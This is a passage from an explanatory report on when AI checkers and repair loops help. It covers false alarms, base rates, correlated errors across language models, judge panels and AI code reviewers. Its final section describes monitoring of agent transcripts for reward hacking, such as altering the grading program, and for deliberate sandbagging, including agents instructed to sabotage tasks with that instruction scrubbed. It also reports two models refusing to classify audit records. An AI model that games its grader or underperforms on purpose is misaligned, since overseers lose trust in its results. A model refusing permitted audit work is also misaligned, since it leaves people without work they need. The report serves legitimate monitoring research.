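is therefore the break-even condition again.

Their method, Calibrated Answer Repair, applies the rule to each draft separately. The model first inspects the draft for five broad kinds of error without changing anything, and a statistical model then estimates the miss rate from the findings. If the estimate is below break-even, the draft stays as it is. Otherwise the system chooses a specific check, points the model to the relevant passage or calculation, and allows it only to add a missing fact or replace a faulty one.

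| Method | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Implied break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic check and revision | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% |

Putting the measured rates into the rule gives the last column. Part of the improvement comes from leaving many drafts alone, since the 2.1% covers all drafts, including those the system never tried to repair. In the drafts it did try to repair, it recovered 20.3% of missed facts and damaged 5.3% of correct ones.

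Limiting the edits mattered a lot in one test with the model Qwen3-14B. Its unrepaired drafts were right 31.1% of the time, and the full method raised this to 35.6%. Three variants did worse than no repair. Repairing every draft gave 30.4%, removing the pointer to the relevant passage gave 28.9%, and allowing free rewriting gave 27.4%. The test had only 135 questions, so the gaps amount to a handful of answers. However, on a larger set of 1,147 numerical questions, the generic check also lowered accuracy slightly for all three models tested, while the full method raised it by about three percentage points. The full method used 56% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the generic check.

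### When an alarm stops the work

An alarm can also make the worker abandon its attempt and start again. A false alarm then breaks nothing, but it wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates when such alarms are worth acting on for simulated robot arms.

In their model a failed attempt leads to a reset and another try anyway. Catching the failure early saves only the time that the robot would have spent continuing to fail. A false alarm costs a needless reset and a fresh attempt. Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *S* the average time cost saved per failure caught, and *K* the net cost of a false alarm. The highest false alarm rate worth tolerating is then

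f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · S / K

In one main test, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of the failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved the equivalent of 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted about 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even if it raised false alarms on 1.01% of successful attempts. Its designers had aimed for 5%, and the actual rate on new attempts was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than ignoring it. With another robot controller, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

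These low limits come partly from the setting. Every failure was a robot running out of time, so stopping early was worth far less than if it could have prevented breakage or injury. Failures were also fairly rare, and where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor did reduce costs. The response to an alarm mattered too. When the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of a full reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, though the main tests still showed no clear saving.

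For tasks that are cheap to run and have no side effects, starting over works much better than repair. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider a worker that keeps making fresh attempts until the checker accepts one. The final accuracy then approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. For the invoice worker with a 5% error rate, that share is 0.855 / 0.875, or 97.7%. The same checker lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when its flags triggered repairs, but here it would raise accuracy by 2.7 points. In theory this method helps whenever *d* exceeds *f*, because each new attempt faces the same check.

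That result assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of being right. If the worker always misreads an invoice, further attempts only give the checker more chances to accept the wrong amount. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of worker and checker with up to ten attempts per problem, and their formula predicted the measured gains well.

### Rare errors

Monitors that check an agent's individual actions usually look for something rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 0.1% are bad, and a monitor flags 95% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. It catches 950 of the 1,000 bad actions but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 good ones, so fewer than one in 50 flagged actions is bad.

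When failures are rare, people tend to overestimate how many of a "95% accurate" detector's alarms are right, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes it as a particular problem for monitors of AI models, because misbehavior is rare in real use. Test sets often contain many failures, which hides the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluated detectors on agent runs of which 87% had failed, and between 97% and 99% of the alarms were right. At a 10% false alarm rate, its combined detector caught 63% of failures. If only 5% of runs failed, a quarter of that detector's alarms would be right, and if only 1% failed, 6% would be.

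In the example there are about 53 false alarms for every bad action caught, so blocking flagged actions is worthwhile if one bad action would do more harm than 53 needless interruptions. That could easily be true of deleting a customer database, but is unlikely for a badly formatted email. If each alarm triggers a repair, and repairs fix half of the bad actions caught, they do more good than harm only if they break fewer than 1% of the good actions flagged.

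Half of the alarms would be right if the false alarm rate fell to just under 0.1%. Better detection can't achieve this, because catching the 50 missed bad actions would add only 50 true alarms to about 50,000 false ones.

### Long tasks

A small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If a task needs 100 correct steps and each has a 1% chance of error, the agent completes it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, by the same calculation, the probability of success drops below one half at 69 steps.

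If checking and repair fix a share *g* of errors as they occur, where g = d·r, the probability of success becomes

(1 − 0.01·(1 − g))¹⁰⁰

Fixing 30% of errors raises the success rate from 37% to 50%, and fixing 90% raises it to 90%. Fixing 90% of errors takes both a very good checker and very good repairs. If the checker caught 90% of errors and 90% of those were repaired, only 81% of all errors would be fixed.

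This calculation leaves out false alarms, which can occur at every correct step of a long task. The invoice checker fixes 30% of errors but also causes 3% of correct outputs to be broken. Using it after every step would raise the error rate per step from 1% to 3.7% and cut the chance of completing the task from 37% to about 2%. A checker that fixes 30% of errors helps here only if it and the repairs together break fewer than about 0.3% of correct steps.

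The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary and equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers without the checker. Measured results depart from this in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If its errors were independent, it should have completed 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. One explanation is that agents tend to build on their mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks. His later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the rate probably falls as a task proceeds, which would make success on very long tasks more likely than a constant rate implies.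 *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law.

Checking helps most if errors are fixed as they occur. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer programs and found that the agents' high-level mistakes spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. In 60% of cases, the mistake was noticed only at the final step. By then, fixing the original step is not enough, because later steps have used its result.

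### Choosing which outputs to check

A round of repair helps only when the error rate is above break-even, so one remedy is to repair only outputs that are unusually likely to be wrong. Calibrated Answer Repair does this using its estimate for each draft. When several workers have answered the same question, disagreement is a warning sign, so a company might send only close votes to a checker.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, work out when that is the right choice. In their model, nine workers vote yes or no. Normally each errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, something misleads them all, such as a faulty document they all rely on, and each errs much more often. A checker that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict, but the company can check only about a quarter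 of the cases.

| Error rate of each worker when misled | Final errors, checking close votes | Final errors, checking at random | Final errors, checking where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

With the higher error rate, checking close votes is worse than choosing cases at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first. Nine workers who each err 20% of the time all reach the right answer in only 13% of normal cases. When something misleads them and each errs 90% of the time, all nine give the same wrong answer in 39% of cases. Unanimity is therefore about three times as common in misled cases as in normal ones. Misled cases are rare, but they account for 24% of unanimous votes, and practically all of that 24% are wrong. If misled workers err 80% of the time, unanimous votes are equally common in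 both kinds of case, and only 10% of them are wrong.

Checking unanimous votes helps only if the checker doesn't rely on the same faulty document. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni had the checker fail in every misled case, checking everything gave 11.80% errors, slightly more than the 11.57% without checking (with misled workers at 80%).

These results are exact for an artificial model and were not tested on language models. To apply them, a company would need to know how often its own workers are wrong at each vote margin. It can estimate this by having people check a sample of cases, which has to include unanimous ones.

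### Why no single detection threshold works

The detection rate needed to make checking worthwhile depends on the worker's error rate, the false alarm rate and the effects of repair, so no single threshold applies in every case. The last two depend as much on the response to an alarm as on the checker. A figure such as "catches 80% of errors" is therefore not enough to decide whether a company should use a checker.

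*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a single method can vary between agents and tasks. The researchers trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. Given one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, even the best variant for each agent left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 38.5%. On simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always failed, the same method raised one agent's success rate by 2.8 points.

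A threshold on the predicted risk of failure has a similar weakness. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, point out that intervention may help in only one of two equally risky situations. An agent stuck on an impossible task and an agent that has just opened the wrong file may both be 90% likely to fail, but a warning would be of much use only to the second. In a simulated household, they trained one system to predict failure and an otherwise identical one to predict the benefit of intervening. The first system's decisions fell short of the best possible by 0.51 on their scale, and the second's by 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

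The point at which to stop repairing also varies by setting. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, show that another repair is worthwhile only while the probability that the output is already correct is below r / (r + h). This limit ranged from 29% to 95% across their settings, so an output that is 60% likely to be correct should be repaired again in one setting but not in another. Five compulsory rounds of repair raised accuracy from 74% to 87.5% under favorable conditions, but cut it from 70% to 11.6% when the researchers deliberately gave the repairing model unsuitable instructions.

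A company can measure its own rates before switching a checker on. Vasudev and colleagues propose running about 50 tasks with and without intervention and counting how many failures it rescues and how many successes it disrupts. In their pilot on household tasks, intervention rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the full test confirmed the predicted gain. A pilot of that size is much less informative for an agent that rarely fails, because at an error rate of 5%, 50 tasks contain two or three failures, too few to estimate how often a repair succeeds.

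## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes

A company whose agent rarely fails has too few errors to learn which ones a checker would miss. Public benchmarks provide far more, because hundreds of models have answered the same thousands of questions and some leaderboards publish the individual answers. Researchers have used these answers and new experiments to measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

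### Why raw agreement misleads

How often two models agree mostly reflects their accuracy, so it is a poor measure of whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% of questions. If they are each right on only half the questions and still err independently, their results match on 50%.

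The error correlation ρ adjusts for the models' accuracy. But it is based only on whether each model was right, so it treats two different wrong answers as the same error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. This measure is easy to interpret, but it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

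Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would pick the same answer if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions in all. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is the 9.7 points above chance divided by the 34.7 points possible, or 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always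 give the same answer. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its top choice. If one model splits 51–49 between two options and another splits 49–51, they count as agreeing about half the time, although their top choices differ.

These baselines assume that all questions are equally hard, or that all wrong options are equally tempting, and neither is true of real tests. A high score therefore shows that two models err together, but not that similar training is the reason. A shared error gets past the checker whatever its cause, but the cause matters to anyone hoping to prevent shared errors by switching to a different model.

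### More capable models err more alike

Kim and colleagues analyzed two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Stanford's HELM. They also estimated how much various features of a pair of models increase the pair's agreement on wrong answers.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
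| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy has a much larger effect than a shared developer. On Hugging Face the two effects are about the same size, and a shared architecture adds another 7.6 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Gorbett and colleagues put identical wrong answers in this study at 17.7% of all questions on Hugging Face and 9.2% on HELM.

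Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the measured overlap in errors. If a benchmark lists the wrong answer to a question, two models that answer it correctly will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

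Two models' errors can also become more correlated while the models share fewer errors, if both become more accurate. For two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their errors, each catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the other's errors, if we count every joint error as a miss. Suppose both start with an error rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3. They share errors on 15% of questions, and each catches 49% of the other's errors. If both error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, they share errors on only 5.5% of questions, but each catches 45% of the other's errors, compared with 63% if the correlation had stayed at 0.3. The final output is still much better, because the worker makes fewer errors.

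Models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and all nine showed this tendency even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If their free-text accuracy was about the same, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from its relative, so it caught at most half of them, but it could have caught up to two thirds of the Llama model's errors. This evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

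### Fifteen models judging the same claims

A company choosing a checker needs to know how many errors get past both agents, and a similarity score doesn't measure that. Gorbett and colleagues measured it for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from five families. They used five datasets of true and false claims, covering plain facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, inferences from short texts and film reviews. For each of the 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, they mainly report the share of false claims that both models accept.

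The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability of "yes". They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. A probe can pick up information that the model does not express in its answer.

When the researchers set both methods to accept the same number of claims, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims based on their outputs and 9.1% based on probes of their internal activity. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy rather than greater independence. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

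Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. The table gives results for mass-mean probes, which compare the model's average activity on true and false claims, and logistic probes, which are standard fitted classifiers.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
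| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families helps little partly because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest is the overlap expected when two models each make a fair number of mistakes. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and left them at 8.4% with the other, so the benefit is between zero and one percentage point. Shared error in individual combinations ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company has much more to gain from measuring particular pairs than from simply choosing models from different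 families.

On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. However, these models gave one-word verdicts, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it. A current model that reasons before it answers would probably make fewer errors on such claims.

### Proving shared error without an answer key

All of these measurements require the right answers, which a company usually doesn't have for new work. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without those answers, that some shared errors exist.

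One way to measure shared mistakes is to pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, and ask each model about the two statements separately. Exactly one statement is true, so if two models each accept both, they have both accepted the false one. This shows a shared error without anyone having to know which statement is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

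In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, they both accept the false statement and reject the true one, a mistake called a flip. Without knowing which statement is true, a reader can't distinguish two models that make the same flip from two that are both right.

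No method that uses only the verdicts can raise the lower limit on shared error without further assumptions. If the other statement in a pair were the true one, a pair that both models got backwards would become a pair that both got right, but every verdict would stay the same. For the same reason, the only upper limit on shared error comes from assuming that every statement both models accept is false.

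The models' raw outputs often contradicted themselves, and the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. This was partly because many models tended to say yes to everything. With that bias removed, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the provable floor was only 2% to 11%.

The floor can therefore be close to zero even for two good models that share many errors, because the more consistent a model is, the more of its errors are flips. Suppose a company asks two agents whether an invoice is for more than $5,000, and separately whether it is for $5,000 or less. If both agents misread $4,500 as $5,400, both will answer yes and then no, so they share an error without contradicting themselves. The method also fails if the two statements are not true opposites, which is a risk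 when a model writes them.

People can look for the remaining errors by starting with the claims that the models came closest to rejecting. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. Among the tenth of claims nearest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Detectors trained on labeled shared errors worked well on the dataset they were trained on but much less well on others.

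### What a panel of checkers is worth

If one checker misses too much, a company can add more and take a vote. When *k* checkers err independently, averaging their votes divides the random variation by *k*. When each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the same averaging only divides it by

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of checkers is the number of independent checkers that would be equivalent to a correlated group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation would help more, raising the effective number for the nine judges to about 3.5.

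The nine judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the most common response from 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so checking for disagreement would not have caught the error. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9% of those. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

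*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 mostly newer models from ten developers on the same three collections of questions.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, 9 judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective number, 32 judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Majority of 9 right (best single judge) | 72.0% (71.8%) | 77.7% (84.2%) | 88.7% (91.2%) |
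| Majority of 32 right (best single judge) | 68.6% (72.0%) | 86.5% (85.3%) | 93.0% (93.5%) |

The larger panel is worth slightly less than the smaller one on every collection. This means the average correlation on MNLI must be about 0.49 in the larger panel, up from 0.39 in the smaller. Pairs from the same developer can't account for the rise, since they make up only 8% of the pairs in the larger panel and 6% in the smaller. The higher correlation might reflect the trend toward more similar errors, but two panels are too few to tell.

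Li and colleagues get the same answer from the same formula, but they dispute that a panel has one effective size. The formula records only whether each judge matched the most common human answer, not which wrong answer the judge gave or how much people disagreed. Li and colleagues found that the panel reproduces the full spread of human answers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and that its departures from that spread are as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. For a company that wants to know whether an invoice entry is right, the original count of about two is the most relevant.

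The two studies also differ on why the errors are correlated. Kohli argues that difficult questions explain little of the correlation. Simulated judges that erred independently within each of three difficulty levels reached 94% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 72% for the real panel, and difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. Li and colleagues caution that varying difficulty can also produce clusters of errors like those they observed. Kohli's test doesn't rule this out, because it ranks questions by how much people disagree about them, and a question that people find easy can still be hard for every model.

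The two studies reach different but compatible conclusions about what can be done. Kohli tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, and the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Li and colleagues instead changed which models voted. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two, choosing the swaps that gave the highest accuracy. This raised the majority's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, even though the replacements ranked between 11th and 32nd individually. The strong models they removed had been making the same mistakes as the ones they kept. Because they chose and tested the panels on the same questions, the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

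### Whether to choose a checker from another developer

The argument against bothering to mix model families is that family seems to make little difference. Gorbett and colleagues found a benefit of one percentage point at most. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, though there were only two same-family pairs. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels limited to one model per developer and found almost the same variety of errors in both.

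*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher figure for forecasting. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors (the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1) had an average correlation of 0.77. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because some of the correlation reflects the difficulty of predicting the future. For example, the errors of two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters had nothing else in common.

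The strongest evidence for using a different model as the checker comes from studies in which models check actual work. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and had models judge one another's solutions. Checking helped most when the checker and solver came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. One possible reason is that strong models already check their work as they solve a problem, so another check by the same model adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions.

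These results have two weaknesses as evidence about developers. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although Alibaba developed both. Also, when a strong model checks other families, some of the models it checks are weaker than those in its own family, so they make more errors, and those errors are probably easier to spot.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found similar results in *SynthAVE*. They had seven models check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "color: silver", using three prompts for each model. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. All 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but no single combination was more accurate than the majority vote. The accuracy figures are somewhat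 inflated because the researchers usually accepted a label without human review if the panel agreed with it. Among vision-language models, which answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that reviewers running on different models had fewer findings in common than two sessions of the same model.

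Separating two decisions resolves much of this dispute. The first is whether to use a different model or a fresh copy of the worker as the checker. There is good reason to use a different model, because Lu and colleagues found self-checking least useful and the Amazon study found that changing the prompt helped less than changing the model. The skeptical studies don't contradict this, since they only compare different models with one another. The second decision is which of two models to use when both differ from the worker. In that case, the developer's identity is a poor guide to which model will catch more errors.

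The benefit is also small enough that a modest loss of checker accuracy can cancel it. Suppose the worker and checker each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as mixing model families did with mass-mean probes, would raise the share of the worker's errors that the checker exposes from 51% to 59%. But if the less correlated checker accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the improvement disappears. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends using models with different training histories alongside human review and rule-based checks. Human review and rule-based checks are likely to differ from the worker far more than another language model does.

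### Fixed questions and real work

Most of these studies have models answer fixed questions or judge fixed claims. The studies by Lu and colleagues and by the Amazon researchers come closer to real checking, but their models review only a short solution or a single statement. None of the studies has one agent review hours of another's programming or research, so the correlations may not apply to that kind of review.

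These measurements could overstate how often models make the same mistakes in long work. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong can easily choose the same one, whereas two agents that both write a faulty program will rarely write the same program. A checker may also be able to recognize an error in a task it couldn't have done itself, for instance by noticing that the figures in a report don't add up. Tools make errors still easier to catch, because a crash reveals a fault even if both models expected the program to run.

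These measurements could also be too low. A model judging a fixed claim is not shown the worker's argument for it, while an agent reviewing a long document reads pages of reasoning that may lead it to the same mistake. Long work also contains omissions, such as a requirement that the worker missed. The checker then has no wrong statement to flag and must identify the missing requirement itself, but a requirement that one model easily misses may also be easy for the other to miss.

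## Experiments on how many errors an AI reviewer catches

The most direct way to measure what a checker misses in longer work is to give it finished examples with known faults. Researchers have done this with software, documents and records of agents' tasks. Some also changed one feature of the checker at a time to see which differences from the worker help it find them.

### Claude reviewers on 90 software patches

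*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that ordinary tests had missed. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real software problems with tests of whether a proposed code change, or patch, solves them. A stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, rejects 18.6% of the patches that pass the benchmark's own tests. A reviewer is most useful on patches like these, because nothing else has caught them.

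The sample was 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the original tests, but by the stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Each reviewer received the problem description, the code and the patch. It could write and run its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

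| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | 4.4¢ |
| | Medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5¢ |
| | High | 55% | 6% | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | 2.3¢ |
| | Medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7¢ |
| | High | 51% | 9% | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | 0.2¢ |
| | Medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4¢ |
| | High | 49% | 11% | 0.8¢ |

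At every setting, the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but Opus made nearly all of its gain between low and medium. Haiku at high effort caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus at medium, for about 8% of the cost. But it also rejected twice as many correct patches, and the sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good. Only the Opus results come from a preregistered plan.

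By the stricter tests, about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that error rate, 91.2% of the patches accepted by Opus at high effort would be correct, compared with 83.3% of all patches. About two thirds of the patches it rejected would be wrong.

Running the same reviewer again would probably catch few of the errors it missed. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on all 20, although a sample this small can't rule out changed verdicts in up to 16% of cases.

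### Whether the strict tests demanded too much

SWE-ABS tests are derived from the official fix, so they can require behavior that the problem description never mentions. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the reviews and changed 11 of them. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge, for each wrong patch, whether the description required what the failing test checks. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55, no for 32 and unclear for 14. (The other three fail no test, but people and agents had found inputs that they handle wrongly.)

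Opus at high effort accepted one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement and 17 of the 32 that may not have broken any. Without those 32 patches, its detection rate would be 65% instead of 55%. Only 23 wrong patches would remain, too few to show that high effort works better than low effort in any of the three models.

The 65% is not clearly the better figure, because Opus both judged the requirements and was one of the reviewers, and no person checked its judgments. If Opus tends to read a problem description too narrowly, it would make the same mistake in both roles, and its misses would look like reasonable decisions.

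In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect that the strict test checks for. Opus at high effort described that defect in 22 of its rejections and 14 of its acceptances, so it had noticed the problem in 36 of the 55 wrong patches. A company that read the comments as well as the verdicts would learn of more errors, but it would also have to read more comments about things that don't matter. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. AI models classified all of these comments, again without a human check.

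### Misbehavior in agents' transcripts

A checker sometimes has to read the full record of a task, not just the result. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 such records in a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) and released the 7,179 that come from tasks already public. The labels mark two main kinds of misbehavior. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score by getting around the task, for instance by changing the program that grades it. In sandbagging, it deliberately does worse than it could. To catch either one, as with an honest mistake, a checker has to find a few important steps in a long record.

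The best monitors that METR tested caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior while flagging 5% of the good runs. Access to the agent's written reasoning helped a great deal in catching sandbagging, which often leaves no trace in the output, but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

METR later had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts when it investigated an incident. This prompted *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify any of the records.

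These detection rates may be too high. METR found its 103 natural cases of reward hacking through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so it would have missed cases that left none of those signs. It also looked for natural sandbagging and found no severe cases. Most of the examples come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR instructed to sabotage its tasks. Another model then removed any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious.

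Label quality also limits how precisely anyone can measure false alarms. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumes to be good but has not reviewed are mislabeled. If those 6% contain misbehavior, a perfect monitor would appear to raise false alarms on 6% of these runs, which is more than the 5% at issue. METR therefore reports results only for runs that people have reviewed.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a problem is. Catching more cases means accepting more false alarms, which soon outnumber the real ones when misbehavior is rare. An estimate of how common the problem is doesn't require knowing which alarms are false. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 6.5% of all runs, the share of bad runs is

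(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

The estimate is correct even though the auditor missed a fifth of the bad runs and three quarters of its alarms were false. But it depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the auditor actually flags 6% of good runs, the same result implies that only 0.7% of runs are bad. People therefore need to measure the false alarm rate by checking a sample of runs from the same source.

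### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

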